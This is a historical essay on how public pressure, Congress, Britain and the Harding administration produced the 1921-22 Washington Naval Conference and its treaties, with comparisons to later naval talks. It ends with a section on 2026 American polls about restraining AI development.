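On the day Hughes sent his inquiry, he learned that Britain was proposing its own conference, on Pacific and Far Eastern questions. The news came in a cable from George Harvey, the American ambassador in London, which is summarized in the State Department's *List of Papers*, an index to the diplomatic correspondence. Harvey reported that the British wanted an immediate answer because their government faced a question about it in the House of Commons. He suggested that Harding act first by announcing that the arms conference would also cover the Far East.

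Hughes took this advice within two days. On 9 July he offered to widen the conference and bring in China, and he sent London a draft statement for Harding to publish. The British approved it on 10 July, and newspapers had it the same day. The Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *To Ensure Pease* quotes the statement's explanation that limiting armaments had a "close relation" to Pacific problems. The public therefore knew about a five-power conference, with China joining part of it, two days before Harding signed the act requesting a three-power one.

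France and Italy were included because Hughes had approached the main victors of the war. When Spain asked to attend, the under secretary of state replied that invitations were limited to the four principal Allied powers. With France and Italy present, the conference could also discuss armies, which a meeting of three naval powers could hardly have done. Hughes asked Harding on 9 July whether to limit the talks to navies, and the final agenda included land armaments.

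The American government had its own reasons for adding East Asia. Tarbell lists four matters it wanted assurances about before limiting its fleet: the safety of its Pacific possessions, the Anglo-Japanese alliance, equal access to trade in China, and the territorial integrity of China and Russia. All four depended on Japan, Britain or both. A treaty that covered only tonnage would have left them unsettled, and a Senate worried about Japan might then have rejected it.

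Japan was the most reluctant of the invited governments. On 13 July its foreign ministry welcomed talks on armament but hesitated to discuss Far Eastern problems and asked what these would include. Hughes told Harvey, in the cable filed as the State Department's *500.A4/17a*, that he had not released the Japanese reply, but that the press knew everyone else had accepted and Japan's holding aloof would "almost surely direct opinion against her". Harding's allies in Congress had treated the public demand as an embarrassment in the spring, but by July Hughes was counting on it to move a foreign government.

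The British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, thought Japan might need gentler handling. According to Harvey, in *500.A4/28*, Curzon feared that newspaper reports of a completely open agenda would scare the Japanese off. Japan accepted on 26 July, on the understanding that the governments would adjust the agenda before they met.

Britain confirmed its acceptance on 15 July, as the ambassador reported (Harvey (1921), in *500.A4/20*), but it kept asking for a preliminary meeting on the Pacific, first in London and then in Bar Harbor, Maine. Hughes refused both proposals, although he accepted a British list of subjects after adding Siberia and Yap, a Pacific island that Japan held. A preliminary meeting might have settled the political questions before Harding's conference opened, and if it took place in London, Lloyd George might have directed it. The British had given up the idea by 2 August.

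Formal invitations went to Britain, France, Italy and Japan on 11 August, with a separate one to China for the Pacific and Far Eastern discussions. Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal received theirs on 4 October, after Hughes had consulted the other powers. (EBSCO wrongly dates all eight to August.) Soviet Russia protested twice at its exclusion. Hughes also turned down the Far Eastern Republic, a separate government in eastern Siberia, so the conference would discuss Siberia without delegates from there.

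Harding accompanied the August invitations with a statement that "Productive labor is staggering under an economic burden too heavy to be borne". He called spending on rival armaments wasteful and unproductive. Harding had adopted the taxpayers' argument for a conference, in language that Borah or Harriet Connor Brown could have used, but he rejected Borah's list of countries to invite and Borah's wish to keep political disputes out of the conference.

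### What people hoped for and what officials meant

Before the conference opened, Tarbell heard people all around her predict that it would end war. She wrote that their confidence alarmed the officials who had called it, because these officials meant to limit armaments, not to disarm. They had called it a conference *on* limitation, a title that did not commit them to achieving any.

She mostly agreed with the officials. People who believed their country was in danger would seize any old musket, so a smaller stock of weapons could not by itself prevent a war. Governments also had to deal with the quarrels that made them want weapons. She considered a simple alternative, very close to Borah's original proposal, of cutting appropriations by 50 percent for five years. She thought this would bring enormous relief, but that the relief would last only if governments used the time to build better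 ways of settling disputes.

The agenda therefore irritated her, because it put armament first and East Asia second, as if the conference were "a kind of glorified international committee on tax reduction". Borah worried about the opposite, that disarmament would become incidental to diplomacy. Harding could accept both complaints, since his agenda gave each camp the subject it cared about and left open which had to come first.

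The narrower aim also protected the administration, because a conference to limit battleships might succeed within a few months, while one to end war was bound to disappoint people. But Hughes still needed the public's attention. In early November the State Department denied that the meetings would be ultra-secret. According to a cable in Papers Past, it also gave an assurance that Hughes knew an agreement "largely hinges on liberal public opinion of the world".

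### The delegates and the Advisory Committee

Harding chose four American delegates: Hughes, former Secretary of State Elihu Root, and the Senate's two party leaders, Republican Henry Cabot Lodge and Democrat Oscar Underwood. Wilson had taken no senators to Paris, and the Senate had rejected his treaty. Harding would at least have both leaders defending an agreement they had helped negotiate.

Harding left Borah out of the delegation. The U.S. Naval Institute's history describes Harding as determined to reassert his leadership after giving way to Congress, and including Borah would have reminded everyone that the senator had asked for the conference first. Borah was also likely to oppose any political agreement about the Pacific, and Harding's agenda now required one.

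The delegation also had no women and no one from the labor movement. In August Harding reportedly told Samuel Gompers that he wanted labor represented as far as possible but would choose the delegates for other qualities. He instead gave both groups seats on the 21-member Advisory Committee. Gompers and John L. Lewis of the mineworkers represented labor, and Charles Barrett represented the Farmers' Union. The four women included Alice Ames Winter, president of the General Federation of Women's Clubs. They sat with General Pershing, Herbert Hoover, Theodore Roosevelt Jr. and Stephen Porter, whose substitute for the Borah amendment had failed in June. Harding appointed nobody from the Women's International League, the Federal Council of Churches or Frederick Libby's circle.

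The committee had seats on the floor behind the American delegates, and puzzled foreign attachés asked why it included women. Tarbell called it "a slice of the public" that would link the delegates with everyone else. The seats were a change in diplomatic custom, but the committee had little power. One member later told an audience in Williamstown, Massachusetts, that the delegation had relied on it "only to a small extent". The U.S. Naval Institute printed his talk, which he based on public documents because he had learned so little from serving on the committee.

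The committee was more useful for receiving mail from the public, including the letters about submarines that Libby's National Council had asked people to write.

The body appointed to speak for the public could also take a position on the delegates' behalf, as it did when Hughes read out its statement in favor of keeping submarines. The statement helped him resist a campaign by part of the public to abolish them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* points out that the American delegates never had to state their own view with complete clarity, because three other powers already opposed abolition.

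### Why Hughes opened with a list of ships

Harding told Navy Secretary Edwin Denby that he wanted a plan "sufficiently drastic" to convince the country that he was sincere, and one that would guarantee him the support of Congress if "any European powers" refused it. He told Hughes that the Americans would talk sweetly and patiently at first, but that if the others would not agree, the Americans would say "God damn you, it's a race!"

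The generous offer and the threat worked together. Congress had to vote money for the unfinished battleships every year, and it might not have kept doing so. If Britain or Japan publicly refused a large American sacrifice, senators who wanted to cut spending would find it much harder to blame Harding for the cost of building. A vague proposal could not have had this effect, because every government could have accepted it in principle and then blamed the others when nothing happened.

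According to The National Interest's *The Boldness of Charles Evans Hughes*, Hughes understood that Harding's earlier preference for building first and negotiating later would provoke the other navies to build more.

To make a specific offer, the Americans needed a way of measuring navies that nobody could easily manipulate. According to the former adviser, the Navy Department decided against comparing budgets because governments could disguise them and costs differed greatly between countries. Counting sailors raised similar problems with wages and reserves, so the department settled on the displacement of ships, in tons.

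The administration also needed a starting point, and Theodore Roosevelt Jr. and Admiral William Pratt proposed using each navy's existing strength. This avoided an argument that could have gone on for years, since each navy could produce a war plan to justify the fleet it wanted. Under the resulting plan, which Harding and Hughes printed, the three powers would abandon their capital-ship programs, scrap some older ships, and accept limits that roughly preserved their existing relative strength.

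Hughes kept the plan secret until he read it out on 12 November. Only the delegation, its technical naval committee and two clerks knew what he would propose. The former adviser thought the Republicans badly needed an international success to set against the Democrats' failure with the League, so a leak that let opponents organize beforehand would have hurt the administration at home as well as abroad.

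Tarbell gives the tonnage that each country would give up:

| | Tons of capital ships | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 45% |
| Britain | 583,375 | 31% |
| Japan | 448,928 | 24% |

The United States offered to scrap the most tonnage, which helps explain the cheering. About 618,000 tons of this was in fifteen ships still under construction, counted at their finished size, and the rest was in fifteen old battleships. Hughes was giving up what would have become the world's most powerful fleet, but Congress might have refused to pay for its completion.

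Hughes proposed a ten-year pause in building, which was more than many campaigners had asked for. Tarbell recalled that the most optimistic people had suggested five years. From then on, churches and women's organizations that had been demanding a policy had the administration's proposal to defend. Some asked for more, but the argument was now about that proposal.

The other governments also had to answer in public, and three days later, in open session, Arthur Balfour for Britain and Admiral Kato for Japan accepted the plan in principle. Kato promised "a sweeping reduction" in Japan's naval armament. Both countries could still bargain over details, as Japan did, but rejecting the whole plan had become very awkward.

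The method had drawbacks. The former adviser argued that because Hughes had presented a complete plan and held nothing back to trade, he had to concede a limit on Pacific fortifications when Japan objected. Tarbell saw another drawback in Hughes addressing his proposals only to Britain and Japan, which she compared to inviting eight guests to dinner and talking to only two of them. She thought this slight to France contributed to its delegation's bad temper later that month. More courtesy might not have changed much, though, because France had its own reasons to resist limits on its army.

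### The treaties in the Senate

The conference ended on 6 February 1922, and the Senate voted on the main treaties in late March. Approval required two-thirds of the senators present.

| Treaty | Date in 1922 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Power Treaty on Pacific islands | 24 March | 67 | 27 |
| Five-Power Treaty on naval limits | 29 March | 74 | 1 |
| Treaty on submarine warfare and poison gas | 29 March | 72 | 0 |
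| Nine-Power Treaty on China | 30 March | 66 | 0 |
| Treaty on the Chinese customs tariff | 30 March | 58 | 1 |

Lodge sponsored the resolutions approving the two China treaties (Voteview, *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 295* and *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 296*). Only the Four-Power Treaty was in serious danger of rejection. It required the United States, Britain, Japan and France to confer about disputes among themselves over the Pacific, and to consult if another country threatened them there. This looked to Borah like an alliance, which he had fought the League to avoid.

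According to Sherman in *News Review of Current Events*, the bitterest argument came on the Monday before the vote. Borah read into the record a stenographic report of remarks attributed to Paul Cravath, a New York lawyer with clients in high finance, about an understanding between Britain and the United States. The report suited Borah's case because it linked bankers, secret diplomacy and the British.

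The U.S. Naval Institute's *Notes on International Affairs from March 5 to April 5* records that the Senate rejected 31 amendments and reservations and adopted one, by Frank Brandegee of Connecticut. Brandegee's reservation stated that the treaty involved no commitment to use armed force, no alliance and no duty to join in anyone's defense. He had opposed the League as firmly as Borah, and his reservation gave other opponents of the League a way to vote for the treaty. Borah, Hiram Johnson, Robert La Follette and Joseph France of Maryland were the only Republicans who voted against it.

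The treaty passed with the votes of 55 Republicans and 12 Democrats. It needed 63 of the 94 votes cast, so the Republicans could not have approved it alone, and it would have failed if five supporters had changed sides. Underwood was one of the twelve Democrats. Harding's decision to put him on the delegation looks shrewd in retrospect, although nobody can say how many Democrats followed him.

Borah supported the naval treaty five days later. Defeating the Four-Power Treaty would have put the naval treaty at risk, because both were parts of the same bargain. In the debate, Borah credited public opinion with bringing about the conference and said the delegates had done all they could (Congressional Record, 1922). But he said he would consider the naval treaty "a disaster rather than a benefit" if people thought it completed the work.

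The naval treaty came into force on 17 August 1923, when the governments deposited their ratifications. Harding had died two weeks earlier.

### What campaigners did not get

The first failure was over armies. On 21 November the French premier, Aristide Briand, told an open session that France faced danger from Germany and Russia and could not disarm without guarantees. Tarbell wrote that a third of Hughes's agenda disappeared in an hour. Briand did mention plans to halve the French army and cut compulsory service from three years to eighteen months, but he spoke so long about the danger that some listeners denied he had mentioned them. Since the United States and Britain would not promise to defend France on the Rhine, they had little to offer in exchange for a limit on its army.

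Those who wanted a smaller navy than the existing one were also disappointed. During the naval debate, Senator John Sharp Williams of Mississippi read out a World's Work article on the treaty's effects. According to the article, the treaty would cut the existing American fleet by only 4,000 tons of capital ships, while allowing 135,000 more tons of aircraft carriers. The resulting navy would probably cost $50 million a year more than the current one, though $120 million less than the one the country had been planning. This fell short of the radical reduction that women's organizations had asked for.

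Borah likewise expected naval budgets to remain almost the same. His amendment had called for substantial cuts every year for five years, but the treaty contained no schedule of spending cuts. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, finance ministers slashed defense budgets over the next five years, and legislatures cut both men and money for their navies. The treaty made those savings easier but left the decision to each legislature.

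The conference set no limit on the number of submarines. The separate treaty against poison gas, which the Women's International League had wanted, never took effect because France did not ratify it. Some pacifists sought the abolition of all weapons, but their proposal was never on the agenda.

Hughes's opening speech gave no encouragement to supporters of a permanent association of nations. He reviewed earlier attempts at disarmament but went directly from the Hague conference of 1907 to 1921, leaving out the League's work. Several of the delegates in the audience had been doing that work in Geneva. Tarbell noticed that they took the hint and, for the rest of the conference, would discuss the League with reporters only in private and never for publication.

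## How much of the conference public pressure explains

In 1922 Borah told the Senate that public opinion had brought about the conference, and historians still disagree about whether he was right. John Chalmers Vinson largely agreed with him in *The Parchment Peace* (1955). According to Marabell, Vinson argued that organized groups convinced senators that the public wanted a conference, and that the votes in Congress then helped change the administration's mind. Vinson gave particular credit to five groups led by women: the Women's Committee for World Disarmament, the League of Women Voters, the National Consumers' League, the National Council of Jewish Women and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union. The Melbourne Age's correspondent, however, was more impressed by the churches.

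In the U.S. Naval Institute's history, Roger Dingman argues that leaders sent negotiators to Washington to gain domestic political advantage. He writes that Harding "resisted at first, wavered as popular support for disarmament crested, and gave in". Dingman and Vinson disagree less than they appear to, since a conference could help Harding politically only if many people wanted one. Their remaining disagreement is over whether campaigners forced a reluctant President to act or gave a willing one an opportunity.

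Other historians focus on British decisions. Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, thinks Dingman pays too much attention to "parochial interests". He argues that Britain accepted limits because its Cabinet no longer believed battleships would decide naval wars.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the different archives the two historians used. Marabell worked from Frederick Libby's papers, which are full of plans for speeches and petitions, while Gamble read Cabinet and Admiralty records, mostly memoranda about ships. Neither kind of record shows why politicians changed their minds. Gamble complains that the Cabinet papers too often give conclusions with "only scant summaries of the preceding discussions".

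### When the movement began

If campaigners caused the conference, they must have had a sizable movement before Congress and Harding acted. Robert Osgood, a scholar of American foreign policy, thought they had one by December 1920, when the navy's request for money and Borah's resolution appeared together. Marabell thinks this is too early. Libby, who was as close to the movement as anyone, had trouble getting much support until late the following spring, and Marabell notes that other historians have found the peace societies slow to act. Vinson himself wrote that the navy's request and Borah's resolution drew an enthusiastic response in December, but little else.

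Libby's difficulties are weaker evidence than they seem. He relied on a Quaker bureau that kept sending him to people who already agreed with him, so he could easily miss support growing elsewhere. The New York World was already campaigning that winter, and the Women's Committee held its Easter meetings in March. Libby himself recalled that the growth of peace sentiment in the spring of 1921 was "as striking as was the lack of coordination" among the peace movements.

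Osgood's date fits the newspaper campaign, while Marabell's fits the later campaign by organizations. In December, disarmament had a Senate sponsor and a newspaper's support, but hardly anyone was organizing meetings. When the Senate voted on 25 May, women's organizations had been lobbying for two months. The clergy held Disarmament Sunday and petitioned Harding in June, too late to have influenced the Senate. If public pressure influenced the senators, it came mainly from women, taxpayers and the press.

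### Judging opinion without polls

The share of Americans who wanted a conference in 1921 is unknown, because scientific opinion polls began only in the mid-1930s. In *Peace and Disarmament*, a study of naval arms control after the Washington conference, Fanning (1994) deals with this by comparing pressure groups in the United States, Britain and Japan and the political systems they worked in. He finds that Americans were hostile to the cost of munitions, that the British were much less so, and that some Japanese shared the American hostility.

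The available proxies for public opinion measure different things. The clergy's petition shows how many ministers an organization could reach, editorials show which arguments were in circulation, and the votes on the Borah amendment show what members of Congress thought it was safe to support. None measures salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. A voter could sign a petition against battleships and still choose a congressman for his views on farm prices.

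Elections also offer little evidence of how much public pressure mattered. Harding won in November 1920, a month before Borah introduced his resolution, and the next congressional elections came in November 1922, after the Senate had approved the treaties. Politicians therefore had to guess whether voters would punish or reward them over the conference, and historians most need evidence of what they guessed.

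Private records are the best place to look for politicians' fears about public opinion, and Gamble found a good British example. On 10 June 1921, a defense committee of ministers and advisers discussed building a naval base at Singapore, at an estimated cost of £4.9 million over eight years. The members thought the strategic case was irrefutable, but they feared that if news of the spending leaked, it "might even occasion" the government's fall. Six days later, the Cabinet approved the base on condition that there would be no major spending for two years. Ministers did not need petitions about Singapore to worry about taxpayers, so counting petitions would miss this kind of influence.

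### What Britain and the dominions proposed

Britain came to the idea of a conference differently. Erik Goldstein, in Goldstein and Maurer's collection, traces its rethinking to the approaching end of the alliance with Japan, a new administration in Washington and the first Imperial Conference since the war, all of which fell close together. In February 1921 the Canadian prime minister, Arthur Meighen, suggested replacing the alliance with a wider pact. He also wanted to send a Canadian envoy to ask the Americans about a conference on the Pacific.

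Lord Lee, the new First Lord of the Admiralty, twice publicly invited the Americans to discuss naval disarmament, in a speech to naval architects on 17 March and in an interview with Adolph Ochs of the New York Times on 22 April. According to Gamble, Harding's administration ignored both invitations. Fanning nevertheless describes London as more reluctant than Washington in 1921. Both accounts can be right, because Lee pursued disarmament well before Lloyd George, who took little interest in it until the Imperial Conference and the alliance forced him to.

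The Cabinet discussed the alliance on 30 May. Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, recommended renewing it for four or five years. Churchill and Lee thought it was poisoning relations with the United States, and Lee proposed a Pacific conference that would lead to a pact among the three powers. The ministers decided to renew the alliance for a shorter term than before, and to ask the dominions to support an approach to Harding about calling a Pacific conference. In Gamble's account of the meeting, they argued about Japan, China and American dislike of the alliance. Borah's amendment, which the Senate had voted on five days earlier, does not appear in that account.

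At the Imperial Conference, which opened on 20 June, William Hughes of Australia and William Massey of New Zealand wanted to keep the alliance. Meighen rejected renewal in any form, arguing that an arms agreement with the new American administration would be easier without the alliance. British leaders had noticed the American campaign. Lloyd George praised American opinion for "showing so much earnestness" about disarmament, and Curzon told the premiers that the Senate had authorized Harding to discuss it with Britain and Japan.

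The premiers could not agree on the alliance, and Curzon believed that it would expire on 13 July. On 30 June the Lord Chancellor removed the deadline by ruling that nobody had legally ended the alliance. The next day the premiers agreed to approach the United States, Japan and China about a conference, and on 5 July Curzon asked the American ambassador, George Harvey, to propose that Harding call one. The conference would deal with the Pacific and might also end naval competition.

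The British did not want to look like the organizers. Gerard quotes Japanese telegrams from the memoirs of Herbert Yardley, who ran the American code-breaking bureau. In one, dated 8 July, the Japanese ambassador in London reported that both Curzon and Japan wanted the invitation to "appear to proceed" from Washington. Many of these telegrams survive only in Yardley's book, so they are hard to check. But the State Department's list of papers supports this one. It records that on 9 July Harvey sent home an official newspaper statement denying that Britain had taken the initiative.

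Gerard suspects on this evidence that Britain called the conference through the United States, but the two governments more likely decided on different conferences in the same week and then combined them. In the cables, Secretary Hughes first asked only about arms, and he added East Asia after hearing of the British proposal. If he had been carrying out a British plan, he would presumably have started with the Pacific.

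### Why Harding acted in July

The table combines Gamble's dates for the British moves with the American votes and decisions.

| Date in 1921 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March, 22 April | Lee invites the Americans to discuss naval limits |
| 18 April | Harding tells women's deputations that formal peace must come first |
| 25 May | The Senate adds the Borah amendment, 74 to 0 |
| 30 May | The British Cabinet decides to seek a Pacific conference |
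| June | Harding tells House Republicans that he does not mind how they word their support |
| 29 June | The House accepts the Borah amendment |
| 2 July | Harding signs the resolution ending the war with Germany |
| 5 July | Curzon asks Harvey for a conference |
| 8 July | Hughes sounds out four governments about arms talks |
| 12 July | Harding signs the naval act containing the amendment |

Harding acted after both votes on the amendment and four days before it became law. Battleships had been just as expensive in March, and Britain's alliance with Japan just as worrying, yet he did not take up Lee's invitations. Cost and strategy alone therefore do not easily explain the timing. Three things changed between April and July: Congress voted, the war with Germany formally ended, and Britain proposed a conference.

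The legal end of the war fits the timetable that Harding gave the women's deputations in April. If Hughes drafted his inquiry independently of the British proposal, the proposal cannot have started the American planning, although it did shape what followed. The best evidence that Congress influenced Harding is his June letter to House Republicans. His spokesmen had opposed congressional action in the spring, but he gave way before the war had legally ended and before Curzon approached Harvey.

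The letter also helps to reconcile Vinson with Dingman. If Harding had only wanted credit for a peace initiative, he could have taken the easy opportunity Lee offered him in March. But Republican leaders in the House were then resisting every disarmament proposal, and a conference might have divided the party. After the Senate's unanimous vote, refusing to hold one would have divided it more. Fanning notes that Harding wanted an issue to strengthen his position with his own party, and by June disarmament had become such an issue. The campaign could make a conference advantageous to Harding without changing his convictions about battleships.

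Harding might well have called a conference eventually without public pressure. He had already offered to work with other nations on reducing arms, though he may have preferred to wait until the American fleet was stronger. The pressure therefore better explains why he acted in 1921 than why he was willing to negotiate at all.

### Cost, strategy and decisions already made

Gerard compared Washington with the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear limits in 1972, to find common causes. He concludes that security mattered most, but that cost and new weapons were also important. Governments negotiated when they thought an agreement would leave them at least as safe, which usually meant accepting rough equality with a rival. He considers the belief that public opinion causes such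 conferences "conventional wisdom" that nobody had tested.

The Hague conference of 1899 is hard to explain as the work of campaigners. Peace societies were active in Britain and the United States, but it was the Tsar who called for the conference, and Russia had no such societies. Russia's army wanted a new rapid-fire field gun that the treasury could not afford. A government can evidently propose arms limits for its own reasons, without a popular movement behind it.

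All three of Gerard's cases are negotiations that took place. He does not examine expensive arms races in which nobody called a conference, so he cannot show how often cost or insecurity leads to one. He also does not test the influence of public opinion. His comparison shows that popular pressure is not always necessary, but it does not show how much that pressure contributed in 1921.

Cost explains more about Britain and Japan than about the United States. Japan's naval spending rose from $85 million in 1915 to $245 million in 1921, by Gerard's figures. Fanning thinks the United States could have afforded a naval race but Britain and Japan could not. Naval spending became a problem in Washington mainly because taxpayers and members of Congress objected to it, and Borah and the women's organizations were encouraging those objections, so it makes little sense to treat cost and public pressure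 as rival explanations there.

Britain also had strategic reasons to accept limits. Disputes over the battle of Jutland and over submarines had weakened the Cabinet's faith in the battleship, and it ordered an inquiry that the Admiralty did not control. In July 1921 the Admiralty asked the dominions to help pay for imperial defense. Meighen refused, and Australia and New Zealand then withdrew their offers. Gamble finds that the British delegation reached Washington ready to accept almost any plan that preserved the right of blockade, the Singapore base and rough equality with the American fleet. He may exaggerate how far the Cabinet had given up on battleships, since it still planned to build four battlecruisers. According to the State Department's list, Britain voted money for a larger navy in early August, after Churchill urged adequate strength before the conference.

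Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that arms control typically ratifies choices governments have already made. Since 1919 British planners had worked on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years, and Parliament had cut the navy severely. The US Congress wanted to balance the budget. When Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, heard about the American invitation, he said there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet", so he wanted to scrap the plan when he could.

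Kato's remark is strong evidence for Japan. The argument works less well for the United States, which had fifteen capital ships under construction and had just voted another $90 million for warships. Congress might later have stopped paying for them, but had not yet done so. Without an agreement, the United States would have had to cancel its ships while Britain and Japan kept theirs. The treaty did more than ratify existing doubts about the three building programs, because it turned those doubts into a decision to stop all three together.

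Costlow also grants that Congress hoped to placate "powerful domestic peace organizations". If so, public pressure helped produce the choices that the treaty then ratified. Fanning reports that Japan also had a campaigner, Ozaki Yukio, a member of the Diet who argued for limits there and in the press and persuaded more politicians to call for talks with Washington.

### Place, date, subject and terms

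American opinion helped decide where the conference met, though the disarmament campaign had little to do with that choice. Lloyd George suggested London, but Curzon predicted that a conference there would struggle against isolationist feeling in the United States, where people already suspected that Europeans would draw the country into European quarrels.

Hughes proposed opening the conference on 11 November, the third anniversary of the Armistice, which suited a government that wanted the public's attention. The date annoyed the British, and Lloyd George called the American plan "amateurish in the extreme". They wanted to discuss the Pacific in August, while the Australian and New Zealand premiers could still attend, because the two could not wait until November.

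Campaigners had more influence on what the conference discussed. Hughes began with arms because that was what Congress had asked for, and the American delegates later kept naval limits as their first priority. According to Gerard, citing Buckley, they did so because ships were a more concrete subject than East Asia and directly affected taxpayers. If the conference had grown only out of the British proposal, arms would probably have come second. According to the official record in the National Library of New Zealand, the premiers attached "a transcendent importance" to the disarmament talks but thought they would go better after an understanding on the Pacific. William Hughes of Australia was blunter, telling reporters in July that "there can be no disarmament until the need for armaments no longer exists," according to Papers Past's *Questions of Moment*.

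Public pressure explains the terms least well. It helps explain the size of Hughes's opening offer, since Harding had asked for a plan drastic enough to convince the country. But no mass meeting had demanded a 5:5:3 ratio, and few petition signers can have had a view on whether Japan should have 60 or 70 percent of American naval strength. Japan's naval leaders settled that question by deciding they could not win a building race.

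On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to try for 65 percent if the Americans refused 70, and to accept 60 only in return for a limit on Pacific fortifications. American code-breakers read the cable, as Gerard recounts, so Secretary Hughes had good reason to hold out for 60. His negotiating position would have been much the same however many letters arrived at the conference.

### Geneva in 1927

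The Washington treaty had not capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to limit these ships, but they failed to reach an agreement. By then the American peace movement was better organized than it had been in early 1921. Fanning describes a number of thriving peace societies, and Libby, who had once struggled to find new audiences, was running one national campaign after another. If organized public support were enough to produce a naval agreement, the Geneva conference should have had a good chance of success.

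It is harder to say how much people cared. Dingman writes that peace advocates thought naval limitation was too well established for one quarrel to destroy it, and were looking ahead to outlawing war. Cruisers were also a poor subject for a popular campaign. In 1921 campaigners could point to fifteen unfinished American battleships and ask taxpayers whether they wanted to pay for them. At Geneva the argument was about the size, guns and numbers of ships that Churchill dismissed as "silly little cruisers".

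The governments wanted incompatible things. Britain insisted on keeping 70 cruisers, more than anyone else. Japan wanted a better ratio than it had received at Washington, and the Americans feared Japan would try to extend the limits on fortifications to Hawaii and the Panama Canal. Before the talks, Admiral Hilary Jones of the US Navy threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth". The senior American diplomat later lost his temper with the British in public.

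No leader had much to lose if the 1927 Geneva naval talks failed. President Calvin Coolidge sent a second-level delegation, and while the talks were failing he calmly announced that he would not seek reelection. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, had paid little attention to the talks and did not expect their failure to hurt his government. Japan's new prime minister was more worried about attacks on Japanese in China. In 1921, by contrast, Harding had a nearly unanimous Congress on record in favor of an agreement.

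Geneva is an imperfect check, because the ships, the leaders and the diplomatic situation had all changed since 1921. The London conference of 1930 is a closer match for Geneva, since it took up the same smaller warships with the same three powers, and this time they reached an agreement. The peace societies had been active before both meetings, but the stock market crashed in October 1929, and governments then believed that cutting their spending would bring back prosperity. Ramsay MacDonald led the British delegation himself, and President Herbert Hoover sent his secretaries of state and the navy. Dingman adds that all three countries had new leaders who wanted an early achievement in the cause of peace. These leaders evidently expected the public to value such an achievement, though no campaign had forced them to seek it.

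## Who wants AI development restrained, and how they are organized

In repeated polls in 2026, most Americans said AI was moving too fast, but far fewer treated it as the issue that decided their vote. People who want AI restraint, meaning any deliberate limit on developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), disagree about what the limit should be. Some would settle for a wait of a few months between models, while others want a worldwide ban.

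### Polls on speed, regulation and superintelligence

In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a sample of 5,119 adults. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, the figures were 64 and 8 percent, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

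These results look almost identical, but Pew recorded 16 percent as "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Among those who gave an opinion on speed, 75 percent in Pew's survey chose "too quickly", compared with 65 percent in AP-NORC's. The two polls therefore don't show that alarm grew between February and September. A question that one pollster has repeated is a better measure of the trend. In June 2026, 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021 (Pew Research Center (2026)).

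Other pollsters asked about priorities or about superintelligence, usually defined as AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers one commissioned for a new group launched by Alex Bores, who had lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry spent money against him. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll whose sponsor is unclear. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, ran an older survey, but they asked people to accept a trade-off.

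| Fieldwork | Source | Sample | Who was behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Gallup | About 3,100 adults | Gallup and the think tank | 80% want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly |
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults | Pew | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly |
| 22–28 June 2026 | Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults | Pew | 52% more concerned than excited |
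| September 2026 | Gold | 1,502 registered voters | Bores's group | Half say AI is moving too fast |
| 15–16 September 2026 | *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters | Unclear | 76% put safety first, 12% innovation |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Labow | 2,140 adults | AP and NORC | 64% say AI is developing too quickly |
| Late September 2026 | Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Bryson Gillette | 58% oppose companies building superintelligence |

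Bores's group had an obvious interest in finding that people were alarmed, yet it found the smallest share who think AI is moving too fast. Asking people to choose between safety and innovation is less informative, because almost everybody likes safety when they don't have to give anything up for it. Gallup's question was better in this respect, although "more slowly" could mean a delay of weeks or decades.

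Opposing superintelligence is also different from supporting a law against it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system, so many people may have been objecting to an uncontrolled one. A 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans in a September poll likewise wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

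Democrats and Republicans are closer on AI than on most subjects. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the lack of polarization "particularly striking". He thought either party could gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach.

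Neither had done so by the fall. AP-NORC found that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. Pew's February survey, as reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 67 percent did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59 percent did not trust the companies. Many people evidently want AI controlled but have little confidence in anyone who might do it.

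### How much voters care

In the poll for Bores's group, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found much the same after the November elections. He said in a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

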